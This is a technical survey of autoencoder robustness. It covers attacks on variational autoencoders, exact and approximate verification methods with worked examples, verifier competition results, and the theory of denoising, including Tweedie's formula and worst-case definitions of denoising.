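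To fix this, they maximise the change in the output multiplied by the sum of the changes at the intermediate layers. By the product rule, the gradient then includes the output change multiplied by the gradients at those layers, so the search still has a direction to follow when the gradient of the output change is close to zero. On NVAE, a deep variational autoencoder with many such layers, the new attack caused 38 to 57 per cent more output distortion than latent-space attacks of the same size. On two of the networks with milder shrinkage, it did no better than existing attacks, which supports the explanation.

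The difference between the two attacks was larger for networks with a defence that moves each code towards more probable values before decoding. When Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues adapted both attacks to this defence, the new attack caused up to 102 per cent more distortion than the older one on NVAE and up to 78 per cent more on a β-VAE, a network trained with the weight β described above. Much of the defence's apparent success had therefore come from weakening the older attack.

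The only evidence for some defences is that they resist attack. Saseendran and colleagues report that an ordinary autoencoder, trained to keep the codes of attacked images close to those of the originals, withstood attacks better than several robust variational autoencoders, including a Lipschitz-constrained one, and generated better images. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) reports that adversarial training improved robustness and most measures of reconstruction quality. Both results suggest that robustness need not reduce image quality, but neither comes with a certificate, and a stronger attack could reduce the measured advantage.

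Attacks and proofs can also rank networks differently. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the maximum-damage attack produced a smaller error on the adversarially trained network (0.0093) than on the CIVET network (0.0124), but the certified error was larger for the adversarially trained network (0.0760) than for the CIVET network (0.0153). The attack may have missed inputs that cause larger errors on the adversarially trained network, or the bound proved for that network may be loose. Deciding between these explanations would take a stronger attack or a tighter proof.

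## How the properties are proved

Proving a tighter bound usually takes more computation. Exact methods can settle any property of a ReLU network given enough time, but the time can double with each extra ReLU. Faster methods compute a region guaranteed to contain every output. This region is usually larger than the true set of outputs, so these methods can fail to prove a property that holds. The leading tools combine exact and faster methods.

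### Writing the property as a formula

An exact method searches for a counterexample. Böing and colleagues combine the network, the input region and the negation of the property into a single logical formula. This formula has a solution exactly when a counterexample exists, so if the formula has no solution, the property holds throughout the region.

The formula has a variable for the value of each neuron. An affine neuron contributes one equation, which sets its value to a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant. A ReLU that receives y and returns h contributes a choice between two cases:

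(y < 0 and h = 0) or (y ≥ 0 and h = y)

Linear inequalities describe the input region. For the property that the worst-case error is at most τ, the negation is that the input and output differ by more than τ in at least one coordinate. For ε-δ robustness, the negation is that at least one output coordinate differs by δ or more from the same coordinate of f(x*), which is a known constant.

Everything in the formula is linear except the choices between cases. The method therefore needs ReLU or affine neurons, a region with flat sides, and the L∞ or L1 distance. The L2 distance would introduce squares, and Böing and colleagues consider the resulting computation prohibitive.

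An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver looks for a solution to a formula that mixes logic with arithmetic. It first treats each inequality as a true-or-false statement and finds a combination of truth values that satisfies the logic. It then uses linear programming to check whether any numbers fit that combination. If so, those numbers include the counterexample. Otherwise the solver tries another combination, and when none remain it reports that the formula has no solution.

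The earlier example from Böing's thesis is small enough to solve by hand. The network encodes (a, b) as h = max(0, 2a − 0.5b) and outputs (h, 0). With x* = (0.5, 0), ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the reference output is (1, 0) and the formula requires all of the following:

- 0.4 ≤ a ≤ 0.6 and −0.1 ≤ b ≤ 0.1
- y = 2a − 0.5b
- (y < 0 and h = 0) or (y ≥ 0 and h = y)
- h ≥ 1.2 or h ≤ 0.8 or 0 ≥ 0.2 or 0 ≤ −0.2

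The last two alternatives concern the second output, which is always zero, so they are false. Within the box, y is at least 0.75, which rules out the inactive case. In the active case h equals y, and the input (0.6, −0.1) gives h = 1.25. This satisfies h ≥ 1.2, so the solver returns that input as a counterexample. With ε = 0.05 instead, y lies between 0.875 and 1.125, and none of the four alternatives can hold. The solver then reports no solution, which proves the property for that ε.

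Each ReLU has two cases, so a network with m ReLUs can produce up to 2^m combinations. A general-purpose solver such as Z3, which Böing and colleagues used in 2020, starts with no information about which combinations can occur. In two autoencoders that Böing examined, only about 1 per cent of the possible combinations occurred for any input. Solvers designed for neural networks avoid some unnecessary case checks. Reluplex splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it cannot satisfy the constraints otherwise. Its successor Marabou, which Böing used in later experiments, also computes bounds on each ReLU's input, which can rule out one of the cases in advance.

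Better software is unlikely to remove the exponential growth altogether. The problem is NP-complete, because one can translate any instance of 3-SAT, a standard hard logic problem, into a question about a ReLU network. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time.

### From yes-or-no answers to a number

The solver gives a yes-or-no answer for fixed values of ε, δ and τ. To find a robustness radius, Böing repeats the check in a binary search over ε. This works because a network that is robust for one ε is also robust for every smaller one.

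In the example, robustness fails at ε = 0.1, so the search starts with the interval from 0 to 0.1. The checks at 0.05 and 0.075 succeed, those at 0.0875 and 0.08125 fail, and the one at 0.078125 succeeds. After these five checks, the radius lies between 0.0781 and 0.0813, and each further check halves that interval. The true value is 0.08.

To find the worst-case error, Böing and colleagues start with a guess for τ. They double it until the solver finds no counterexample, or halve it until the solver finds one, and then bisect. If a counterexample's error is well above the τ being tested, the search can use that error as the new lower limit.

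The method returns the midpoint of the final interval, which is an estimate of the worst-case error and not a guaranteed upper bound. With the accuracy of 0.025 chosen for the sine waves and heartbeats, the true worst-case error could be up to 0.025 above the reported value. The guaranteed upper bound is the upper end of the interval, where the solver has proved that no counterexample exists.

### Faster bounds

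Faster methods avoid the case splits by bounding each layer's outputs. A network with one input, a, between −1 and 1 shows how much precision these methods can lose. It computes p = max(0, a) and q = max(0, −a), and outputs p − q. This always equals a, so the reconstruction error is zero.

Interval bound propagation, the method behind CIVET, gives p and q a range from 0 to 1 each, so the output lies between −1 and 1, which is exactly right. The reconstruction error is a − (p − q), and subtracting the output's range from the input's gives −2 to 2. This calculation doesn't account for the cancellation that occurs because the output rises and falls with the input.

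This problem affects every autoencoder. Over a box of half-width r, each input coordinate has a range of width 2r. The range computed for its difference from the output is at least as wide, so it includes a value of magnitude at least r. Plain intervals therefore can't prove a worst-case error below r without splitting the box, even for the identity map. Stability and recovery error compare the output with a fixed point, so their bounds have no such minimum, although cancellation inside the network can still make them loose.

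Linear relaxation keeps more of the relationship between neurons. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, describe the widely used DeepPoly version, which places each neuron between two linear functions of earlier neurons. If a ReLU's input y ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, its output lies between 0 and the line

u(y − l)/(u − l)

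If a ReLU's input cannot change sign, the ReLU is linear and needs no approximation. To bound an output, the method writes it in terms of the last hidden layer. It then replaces each neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its coefficient, and repeats this layer by layer back to the network's input.

In the example, the upper lines for p and q are (1 + a)/2 and (1 − a)/2. This gives

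a − p + q ≤ a − 0 + (1 − a)/2 = (1 + a)/2 ≤ 1

The lower limit is −1 by symmetry, so the error bound falls from 2 to 1. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU, so the lower line can have a nonzero slope. With a slope of ½ for both neurons, the terms containing *a* cancel and the bound falls to 0.5. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent.

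The crudest method multiplies the norms of the weight matrices to bound the Lipschitz constant. In L∞, a matrix's norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The two layers here have norms 1 and 2, so the product is 2, although the true constant is 1. Since the network maps 0 to 0, its output has norm at most 2, so the error is at most 1 + 2 = 3. The method is exact in Böing's example, where the norms are 2.5 and 1.

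### Sound and complete methods

A verification method is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves a property or finds a counterexample. The SMT method is both. Intervals, linear relaxation and norm products are sound but incomplete, so a property may hold even when they fail to prove it. An attack can refute a property but cannot prove it.

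Branch and bound turns a fast incomplete method into a complete one. As Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, it first tries to prove the property with a fast bound. If that fails, it picks a ReLU and creates two subproblems, one with the ReLU active and one with it inactive. It bounds each separately and splits again where necessary. If every ReLU has a fixed state, the network is affine and no approximation remains.

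In the two-ReLU example, one split on the sign of a is enough. When a is at least zero, p equals a and q is zero, so the error is zero. The same argument works when a is negative.

| Method | Bound on the reconstruction error |
|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 3 |
| Intervals | 2 |
| Linear relaxation with lower line 0 | 1 |
| Linear relaxation with lower slope ½ | 0.5 |
| One split, then linear relaxation | 0 |

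Branch and bound saves time when a few splits settle most subproblems. For five image classifiers, Ren and colleagues report search trees of 163 to 2,535 subproblems, a tiny fraction of the possible activation patterns. They also found that the bound almost always improves with each split, so a verifier can make several splits at once and return to the skipped steps only if needed. This reduced average verification time by 17 to 30 per cent on 500 problems.

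### Reachable sets for a signal autoencoder

A verifier can compute the set of all possible outputs and compare it with the permitted region, instead of searching for a counterexample. Pal and Johnson (2022) did this in *Safety and Robustness Verification of Autoencoder-Based Regression Models using the NNV Tool*. They describe their work as the first formal verification of autoencoders, although the SMT method had appeared in 2020. Their autoencoder cleans up a sensor signal before it reaches a controller, which could malfunction if the signal were too far from its true value.

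They represent a set of signals as

c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m

where c is a central signal, the vᵢ are fixed signals that describe the directions of variation, and the numbers αᵢ satisfy a list of linear constraints. An affine layer transforms c and each vᵢ and leaves the constraints unchanged. A ReLU splits the set in two if its input can be either positive or negative. The input and output depend on the same αᵢ, so this representation retains the relationship that intervals lose.

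The network had five layers and processed signals of 100 time steps. Each faulty signal contained one spike, a common result of voltage surges in sensors. Pal and Johnson compared the possible outputs with the signal before the fault, so they were bounding the recovery error. They proposed two scores:

- Percentage robustness is the share of time steps at which all possible outputs stay within the tolerance.
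- The un-robustness grade is the largest possible deviation from the true signal divided by the tolerance, so a grade above 1 means failure.

For one signal, the outputs stayed within a tolerance of 0.0389 at all 100 time steps. With a tolerance of 0.0233, they stayed within it at 95. A controller that needs every value in range would still be at risk at the tighter tolerance, even though the signal seems close to passing on the first score.

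Pal and Johnson give the failure a grade of 1.55, which doesn't match their definition. They divide 0.0362, the distance from the output bound to the edge of the permitted range, by the tolerance. The definition requires the distance from the output bound to the true signal, which is 0.0595 and gives a grade of 2.55.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Böing designed the penalty on differences between neighbouring affine pieces, which roughly doubled the robustness radius, to make exact verification cheaper as well. Near a training point x, a ReLU autoencoder computes some affine function Ux + B, and the k nearest other pieces compute Uᵢx + Bᵢ. The penalty adds the following term to the training loss:

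(λ/k) Σᵢ (‖Uᵢ − U‖_F + ‖Bᵢ − B‖₂)

As neighbouring pieces become alike, they merge into fewer, larger ones. In a two-dimensional example, 3,000 sampled inputs fell into 430 pieces without the penalty and 110 with it.

He measured the effect on autoencoders with 100 to 200 ReLUs trained on a sine curve. Without the penalty, the average verification time rose to hundreds of seconds as the networks grew. The penalty made this rise much smaller, and the largest average speed-up was 21 times for ε-δ robustness and 16 times for the worst-case error. The speed-up for the worst-case error suggests that the networks had become easier to analyse in general, not just more robust. Timings varied widely between repeated runs of the solver on the same network, so a single timing is unreliable.

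The penalty acts on the affine functions, but the solver has to work through activation patterns, and two patterns can have the same affine function. Böing's explanation is that some ReLUs stop switching within the region of interest, which leaves the solver fewer activation patterns to work through. Relusplitter provides evidence that such stable ReLUs affect how hard a property is to prove. This tool rewrites a network to have fewer stable ReLUs without changing the function it computes, and the same property becomes harder to prove.

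Other common training methods did not have this benefit. Böing compared seven training methods on five real datasets, using autoencoders with 65 to 84 inputs and hidden layers of 25, 5 and 25 ReLUs. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, produced the most pieces and by far the longest run times, and many of its runs exceeded the 300-second limit. A penalty intended to push the boundaries between pieces away from the training data reduced neither the number of pieces nor the run time. The solver succeeded in every run only for networks trained with Böing's own penalty.

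### Rounding errors and software bugs

In the same comparison, weight decay, which penalises large weights, made some weights so small that rounding errors in the solver caused the verification to fail.

Rounding can also undermine a proof that appears to succeed. Most verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, but computers run networks with floating-point numbers of limited precision. If the largest possible error is extremely close to τ, the network's error may exceed τ when it runs on a computer, even though it would not in exact arithmetic. A user can allow for this by proving a slightly smaller bound than the application needs, with a margin that covers the rounding error. Some tools account for rounding themselves, as PyRAT does when it runs on a CPU.

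*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual verifier competition's rules for borderline cases. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the input constraints by up to a small tolerance. This enlarged the input region, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another submitted an accepted counterexample to it. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the constraints exactly. If the output met the conditions for a counterexample only to within 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the result did not count against tools that had proved the property.

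Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once. A claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check, and a bug in the verifier can make it false. Singh and colleagues built a system that automatically proves that a method's mathematical rules are sound for networks of any architecture. It checks a specification of the rules, not the verifier's code. The competition also tests the tools on problems with hidden counterexamples and on logic puzzles with known answers. In 2026 the organisers recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate, a new tool that had a late bug in its handling of counterexamples. In the long term, the organisers aim to require a checkable proof with every claim that a property holds.

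### What verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

The competition also shows how far the tools have progressed since the first experiments on autoencoders. The network in the 2020 paper had five ReLUs and 390 parameters (weights and biases), and the smallest of Böing's later networks for real data had about 3,600 parameters. The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million.

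The number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard a property is to prove. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow a change to only one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. An image generator with up to 68 million parameters had only five inputs that could vary. Among the networks tested with changes to every pixel of a small image, the CIFAR-100 classifiers had 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and the vision transformers had fewer than 80,000.

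α,β-CROWN won in both years. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe it as combining linear bounds, computed on graphics processors, with branch and bound. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. The runner-up, vibecheck, solved 3,108, and its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

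These figures do not measure the success rate on an arbitrary network, because the people who propose the problems choose the networks, perturbation sizes and time limits, and some remove problems that a basic method can solve. A test on six image classifiers, all trained to be easier to certify, gives a better idea of the remaining difficulty. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5 per cent of the 60,000 problems overall and on 14 per cent of those for the worst network.

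None of the 23 benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe tests whether an autoencoder reproduces its input. Another seven have no description, but their names refer to tasks such as malware classification and cruise control. The closest is probably the image generator benchmark, in which one network takes a distance and four other numbers and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier has to prove that the estimate is close to the original distance. The combined network therefore has to reproduce one of its inputs, but the benchmark does not constrain individual pixels.

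Results for classifiers may not carry over to autoencoders of the same size. To prove that a ten-class classifier is robust, a verifier has to rule out nine possible violations, one for each other class that could get the highest score. An autoencoder for 32-by-32 colour images has 3,072 output values, each of which can be too high or too low, so the verifier has to rule out 6,144. CIVET certified image autoencoders of this kind with interval bounds, but trained them specifically to make those bounds small.

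The competition's file format was another obstacle, because its first version could not express a linear relation between a network's inputs and outputs. One benchmark, which checks an aircraft controller against a linear approximation, needed extra connections that copied the inputs to the output layer. The same workaround works for reconstruction error. Version 2.0 of the format, released in 2026, supports such relations directly. It also supports properties that apply one network to two different inputs, such as Lipschitz conditions.

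## Denoising on average

A denoising autoencoder is trained to make its recovery error small on average over the clean signals and the noise, not to satisfy any of the worst-case properties that verifiers prove. If the error is squared, a formula gives the map with the smallest average error, but even this map can increase the error for some signals.

### Training on corrupted inputs

Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, proposed the method. Each time training reaches an example x, a random process corrupts it into an input y. With squared error, training tries to minimise

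𝔼 ‖x − f(y)‖₂²

where 𝔼 denotes the average over clean signals and corruptions. The 2008 experiments used masking, which sets a fixed share of the input numbers to zero. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010), in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*, also tried Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white.

The identity map does badly at denoising because it leaves the corruption in the output. Denoising training therefore rules out plain copying even when the code is as long as the input. Vincent and colleagues stress that they used denoising only to learn features for classifiers. After training, they gave the encoder uncorrupted inputs.

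A network can fill in a masked number only if the other numbers carry information about it. Vincent and colleagues therefore doubt that masking suits data with very few dimensions. In the toy problem, masking the first coordinate of (t, 0) leaves (0, 0) for every t.

Gaussian noise works better there. Suppose t is uniform between −1 and 1, and both coordinates receive independent noise with standard deviation 0.1.

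| Map | Average squared recovery error |
|---|---|
| Identity | 0.020 |
| Constant | 0.333 |
| Projection | 0.010 |
| Memoriser | 0.031 |

The projection scores best because it removes half of the noise and keeps the signal, but the ranking depends on the noise level. With a standard deviation of 1, the identity scores 2 and the projection 1, while the constant map still scores 0.333. The ranking also depends on which clean signals are included in the average. If only the five training points are included, the memoriser scores best, at 0.0025.

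### The best output is a mean

Many clean signals could have produced a given noisy input y. Let m(y) = 𝔼[x | y] be their mean, weighted by how probable each is given y. This is called the posterior mean. For any candidate output u,

𝔼[‖x − u‖₂² | y] = 𝔼[‖x − m(y)‖₂² | y] + ‖m(y) − u‖₂²

The cross term vanishes because x − m(y) averages to zero. The first term on the right does not depend on u, so the best output is u = m(y). This holds for every y, so the map with the lowest average squared error is f(y) = 𝔼[x | y]. The derivation works for any corruption. The cross-entropy loss used in the 2008 experiments has the same optimum.

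A trained network only approximates this map. It has finite data, and a narrow code may make the posterior mean impossible to compute.

The posterior mean may not be a possible clean signal. Suppose that x is −1 or 1 with equal probability and the noise has standard deviation 0.5. The best map is then f(y) = tanh(4y), which returns 0 for y = 0. In images, this averaging appears as blur. In *Denoising*, Milanfar and Delbracio (2024) describe the alternative of drawing one plausible clean signal at random from those that could have produced y. The result looks sharper, but its average squared error is twice that of the posterior mean.

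### Tweedie's formula

For Gaussian noise, the posterior mean depends on the data only through the density of the noisy inputs. Let y = x + ση, where η is a list of independent standard normal numbers, and let p_σ be the density of y. Then

𝔼[x | y] = y + σ²∇log p_σ(y)

This is Tweedie's formula, which Kadkhodaie, Pooladian and colleagues (2026), in *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality*, credit to Robbins (1956) and Miyasawa (1961). To derive it, write φ_σ for the density of the noise. The density p_σ(y) is the average of φ_σ(y − x) over clean signals x, and the gradient of φ_σ(y − x) with respect to y is φ_σ(y − x)(x − y)/σ². Averaging this gradient over x gives

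∇p_σ(y) = p_σ(y) · (𝔼[x | y] − y)/σ²

Dividing by p_σ(y) and rearranging gives the formula. The gradient of the log-density, called the score, points in the direction in which the density of noisy inputs increases fastest, and the best denoiser moves y in that direction.

The formula does not require knowledge of the clean distribution, which is why geneticists use it, according to *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*. They can estimate the density of their many noisy estimates of genetic effects, but they do not know the distribution of the true effects.

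Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, proved a related result about the density p of the clean data. As σ shrinks,

f(x) − x = σ²∇log p(x) + o(σ²)

where o(σ²) stands for an error that shrinks faster than σ². Vincent had linked denoising to the score in 2011, but only for networks built as the gradient of a model's log-density. Alain and Bengio's result covers any sufficiently flexible network. It is limited, as *Deep Learning of Representations (2013)* notes, to very small Gaussian noise, squared error and continuous inputs. It also needs the clean data to have a density, which signals confined to a thin curve do not. Tweedie's formula still applies to such signals, because the noise spreads them out.

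This result implies that the reconstruction error, the size of f(x) − x, measures how steeply the log-density changes at x, not how probable x is. The error is small at a peak of the density and also at the bottom of a valley between two peaks. In the example with clean values −1 and 1, the map tanh(4y) has zero reconstruction error at 0, where there are no clean data. Bouman and Heskes found well-reconstructed anomalies in such gaps between clusters.

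Alain and Bengio observed the same effect in a denoising autoencoder trained on 10,000 points along a spiral. Near the spiral, f(x) − x pointed towards the nearest arm, and halfway between two arms it was close to zero. They trained several networks and showed the two best-looking results. In another network, f(x) − x pointed in wrong directions far from the spiral, where the training noise was too small to produce any examples.

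### Contraction across the data

Differentiating Tweedie's formula gives the Jacobian of the best denoiser:

J_f(y) = I + σ²∇²log p_σ(y) = Cov(x | y)/σ²

Here ∇² is the matrix of second derivatives, and Cov(x | y) measures the uncertainty left in the clean signal once y is known. Little uncertainty remains in directions where clean signals hardly vary, so the map shrinks differences strongly there. Where clean signals vary widely, x can be estimated from y only to within about σ, so the ratio is close to 1 and the map preserves differences. Alain and Bengio describe the same pattern in the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, which are near 1 along the data and smaller across them.

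If Gaussian data in the plane have standard deviation 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, and the noise has σ = 0.1, the best denoiser multiplies the first coordinate by 1/(1 + 0.01) = 0.99 and the second by 0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.01) = 0.0099. If σ were 0.001 instead, the second factor would rise to 0.99. The denoiser contracts strongly only in directions where the data have a smaller standard deviation than the noise.

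The best denoiser can also move nearby inputs farther apart. For example, tanh(4y) has a slope of 4 at 0, because an input there is halfway between two clean values and it is highly uncertain which one produced it. A low average error therefore doesn't guarantee a small Lipschitz constant or a large robustness radius.

*A Geometric Understanding of Denoising Autoencoder with Applications to Image Denoising* (Yan, Lai and Liao, 2026) bounds the average error when clean signals lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface. Noise with variance σ² in each of n coordinates has an average squared length of nσ². Most of it is perpendicular to the surface, and projecting onto the surface removes that part. The part along the surface turns one clean signal into another, so projection cannot remove it. It contributes an error of order dσ², which is about 1 per cent of nσ² for a ten-dimensional surface in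 a space of 784 pixels. The bound multiplies this term by a constant of at least 4 and adds terms for limited training data and for noise large enough to make the nearest point on the surface ambiguous. It also requires the typical length of the noise to be below the surface's reach, the distance within which the nearest point is always unique.

Crossing surfaces cause further errors. On two crossing line segments, Yan and colleagues found the largest error slightly away from the crossing. The lines there may be close enough for noise to obscure which one a point came from, but far enough apart that choosing the wrong one produces a large error. The researchers also corrupted one handwritten digit 1 twice with noise of standard deviation 0.71 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same network restored one copy as a 1 and the other as a 7.

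### A Gaussian example

The simplest case shows which signals pay for a low average. Let x be a single number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the noise also have variance 1. Then y has variance 2, the gradient of its log-density is −y/2, and Tweedie's formula gives

f(y) = y − y/2 = y/2

The error is f(y) − x = (η − x)/2. Its average square is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, which is the lowest any map can achieve and half the noisy input's average squared error of 1.

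For a fixed clean value x, averaging over the noise alone gives a squared error of

(x² + 1)/4

This error exceeds 1 when |x| is greater than √3 (about 1.73), which happens in about 8 per cent of draws. For x = 3 it is 2.5, two and a half times the error without denoising. The map shrinks every input towards zero, which lowers the average error for common values near zero but raises it for rare values far from zero. Even for common values, some draws of the noise leave the output further from x than the input was. This happens in 35 per cent of all draws of x and η.

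With more coordinates, the problem remains but is harder to see in the total error. If a signal has 100 independent coordinates of this kind, denoising reduces its total squared error from about 100 to about 50 and is extremely unlikely to increase it. Yet about eight of the coordinates have clean values with magnitude above √3, and denoising increases their expected error. A user who cares about the largest error in any coordinate may therefore prefer a different map.

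The denoiser that is best on average also alters clean inputs. It maps a noise-free input of 2 to 1, because most inputs of 2 come from smaller clean values plus positive noise. In the toy problem with σ = 0.1, the best map sends the clean endpoint (1, 0) to about (0.92, 0), because the other clean signals that could have produced this input all lie on the same side of it.

More data and a larger network would only bring f closer to y/2, so these errors are not failures of training. To protect every signal, a definition has to replace the average with a worst case over clean signals and noise.

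### What a good denoiser must satisfy

Milanfar and Delbracio treat a denoiser as a family of maps f_σ, one for each noise level, and call the family ideal if it has two properties. Without noise, the map must return its input, so f₀(x) = x. At every noise level, the Jacobian must be symmetric, which makes f_σ the gradient of a single-valued function. By Tweedie's formula, the posterior mean for Gaussian noise is the gradient of

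½‖y‖₂² + σ²log p_σ(y)

so its Jacobian is symmetric. In the Gaussian example, the family is f_σ(y) = y/(1 + σ²), which is the identity at σ = 0. The first property therefore does not stop y/2, the map for σ = 1, from altering clean inputs. It only requires the user to switch to another map when there is no noise. An ordinary autoencoder with fixed weights has no such switch.

The two properties are also too weak to define denoising. A family of denoisers that uses the identity at every noise level has both properties but removes no noise. Neither property constrains the recovery error, so a definition needs a separate condition on that error. Milanfar and Delbracio acknowledge that most practical denoisers are not ideal.

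### Noise levels unlike those in training

A denoiser that minimises average error is optimal only for the noise level used in that average. The table gives the average squared error of the denoiser y/2, trained at noise variance 1, for other noise variances.

| Noise variance in use | Noisy input | y/2 | Best map for that variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
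| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.25 | 0.80 |

The map still reduces the average error when there is more noise than in training, though by less than a map trained at that noise level would. It increases the average error when the noise variance is below one third.

*Beyond Fixed Inference* (2026) says that image denoisers may perform substantially worse when the noise is much stronger or weaker than in training. In *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*, Saied and Fleuret (2026) trained networks at a single noise level and tested them at many others. The plain networks did poorly away from their training level.

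Their remedy subtracts the image's mean, divides by its standard deviation, applies the network and then reverses both steps. Brightening an image or increasing its contrast then changes the output in the same way. This made the networks much more stable across noise levels. At the training level, it cost one standard network at most 0.15 decibels. (On this scale, 20 decibels means an average squared pixel error of 0.01, and every further 10 decibels divides the error by ten.)

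The remedy worked better for noise above the training level than below it. After rescaling, a flat patch of an image with weak noise resembles a textured patch with strong noise, so training at one level provides examples relevant to others. Saied and Fleuret measured the distance between noisy and clean patches after rescaling. The range containing the central 95 per cent of distances at noise level 10 (on the usual scale of 255 brightness steps) covered 88 per cent of patches at level 50, but the same range for level 50 covered only 19 per cent of patches at level 10.

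Another approach is to train one network on many noise levels without telling it which level applies. Kadkhodaie and colleagues show that the best such "blind" denoiser is

f(y) = y + ∫ σ²∇log p_σ(y) dΠ(σ | y)

where Π(σ | y) is the probability distribution of the noise level given the input. The map averages the corrections for all noise levels, weighted by how well each explains y. If y reveals its own noise level, the blind denoiser is nearly as good as one that receives the level. It can then leave almost clean inputs nearly unchanged, provided that training included weak noise.

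This is possible when inputs have many dimensions but few underlying degrees of freedom, because the many directions in which clean signals do not vary contain only noise. In an experiment with clean data on a two-dimensional plane, estimates of the noise level varied widely when the input also had two dimensions, but were accurate when it had many more.

Markou (2026), in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, tested a blind image denoiser on noise well above its training range. The network has no additive constants, so multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Markou trained it on noise levels up to 64 out of 255. At level 150 the network reached 22.8 decibels, and at level 200 it reached 20.0, compared with 7.4 for the noisy input. Markou evaluated one trained network and did not compare it with a matching version that had additive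 constants, so the experiment does not establish that removing them caused the good results.

Markou also measured the asymmetry of the Jacobian, ‖J − Jᵀ‖/‖J‖, which is 0 for a symmetric matrix, and got 0.93. So f(y) − y is not the gradient of any log-density. Even the best blind denoiser can have some asymmetry, because the weights Π(σ | y) change with y. But image-restoration convergence proofs that assume a symmetric Jacobian do not apply to this network.

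Blind denoising fails when the noise level cannot be inferred from the input. *A statistical theory for blind denoising (2026)* notes that no method can reliably distinguish two noise levels that produce nearly the same distribution of inputs. If a clean photograph of sand matched a noisy photograph of a smooth wall pixel for pixel, a deterministic denoiser would return the same output for both.

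## Denoising as a property that can be proved

A user who needs every signal cleaned, and not just most signals on average, has to state denoising as a worst-case property. Suppose the autoencoder receives x + v, where x is a clean signal and v is an admissible perturbation. Three candidate definitions are:

- Improvement: the output is closer to the clean signal than the input was, so ‖f(x + v) − x‖ < ‖v‖ for every clean x and every nonzero v.
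- Contraction: f is ε-δ robust at x with δ smaller than ε.
- Uniform recovery: ‖f(x + v) − x‖ ≤ δ for every clean x and every v, with δ smaller than the largest ‖v‖.

The table applies these definitions to the four toy maps. For improvement and uniform recovery, the disturbance changes only the second coordinate, by up to 0.1, so the projection is the ideal denoiser. The contraction test uses the point (0, 0) with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and covers the whole L∞ ball. The last column also gives the largest recovery error.

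| Map | Improvement | Contraction at (0, 0) | Uniform recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | fails | fails | fails (0.1) |
| Constant | fails | passes | fails (1) |
| Projection | passes | fails | passes (0) |
| Memoriser | fails | passes | fails (0.25) |

### Improvement at every input

Improvement is the closest of the three to the everyday meaning of denoising, but almost no trained network could satisfy it. If v can be arbitrarily small, the recovery error must shrink to zero along with v, so a continuous map has to copy every clean signal exactly. The map that sends (a, b) to (a + 0.01, 0) reduces a vertical disturbance of 0.1 to an error of 0.01, but it turns a disturbance of 0.005 into the same error, which is twice the size of the disturbance. It therefore fails improvement, although it satisfies uniform recovery with δ = 0.01.

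Improvement also does not require any minimum amount of noise removal. The map that sends (a, b) to (a, 0.999b) has this property, but removes only a thousandth of each vertical disturbance.

Zeno, Ongie and colleagues (2023), in *How do Minimum-Norm Shallow Denoisers Look in Function Space?*, define a related property. A map is contractive toward the training points x₁, …, x_N if there is an α below 1 such that every input y has at least one training point xᵢ with

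‖f(y) − f(xᵢ)‖ ≤ α‖y − xᵢ‖

Denoising can be proved for some networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and one-dimensional data. The proof concerns the network with the smallest weights among those that map every noisy training input exactly to its clean original. Suppose two neighbouring training points are 0 and 0.5, and their noisy copies extend 0.1 to either side. The network then returns 0 for inputs from −0.1 to 0.1 and 0.5 for inputs from 0.4 to 0.6, and its output rises in a straight line in between. Every input between 0 and 0.5 moves closer to the nearer training point, except 0.25, which stays where it is.

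Zeno and colleagues prove that such networks are contractive toward the training points except at one input between each pair of neighbouring points. Strictly, α has to depend on the input, because the ratio of the two distances approaches 1 near those inputs.

This property allows the output to approach any training point, even one that did not produce the input. In the example, a clean signal of 0.3, which was not in the training set, becomes 0.333. The toy memoriser satisfies the property with α = 0, the best possible value.

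### Contraction around a clean signal

Contraction shares two weaknesses with ε-δ robustness. The ball around (0, 0) contains other clean signals, so the projection does not satisfy the definition. The definition also does not depend on the distance from f(x*) to x*, so the constant map and the memoriser satisfy it. Restricting the ball to vertical disturbances would fix only the first weakness.

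The first weakness also affects curved clean sets, because projecting onto a smooth surface preserves movement along it, as *Learning the Projection onto the Data Support* (2026) notes.

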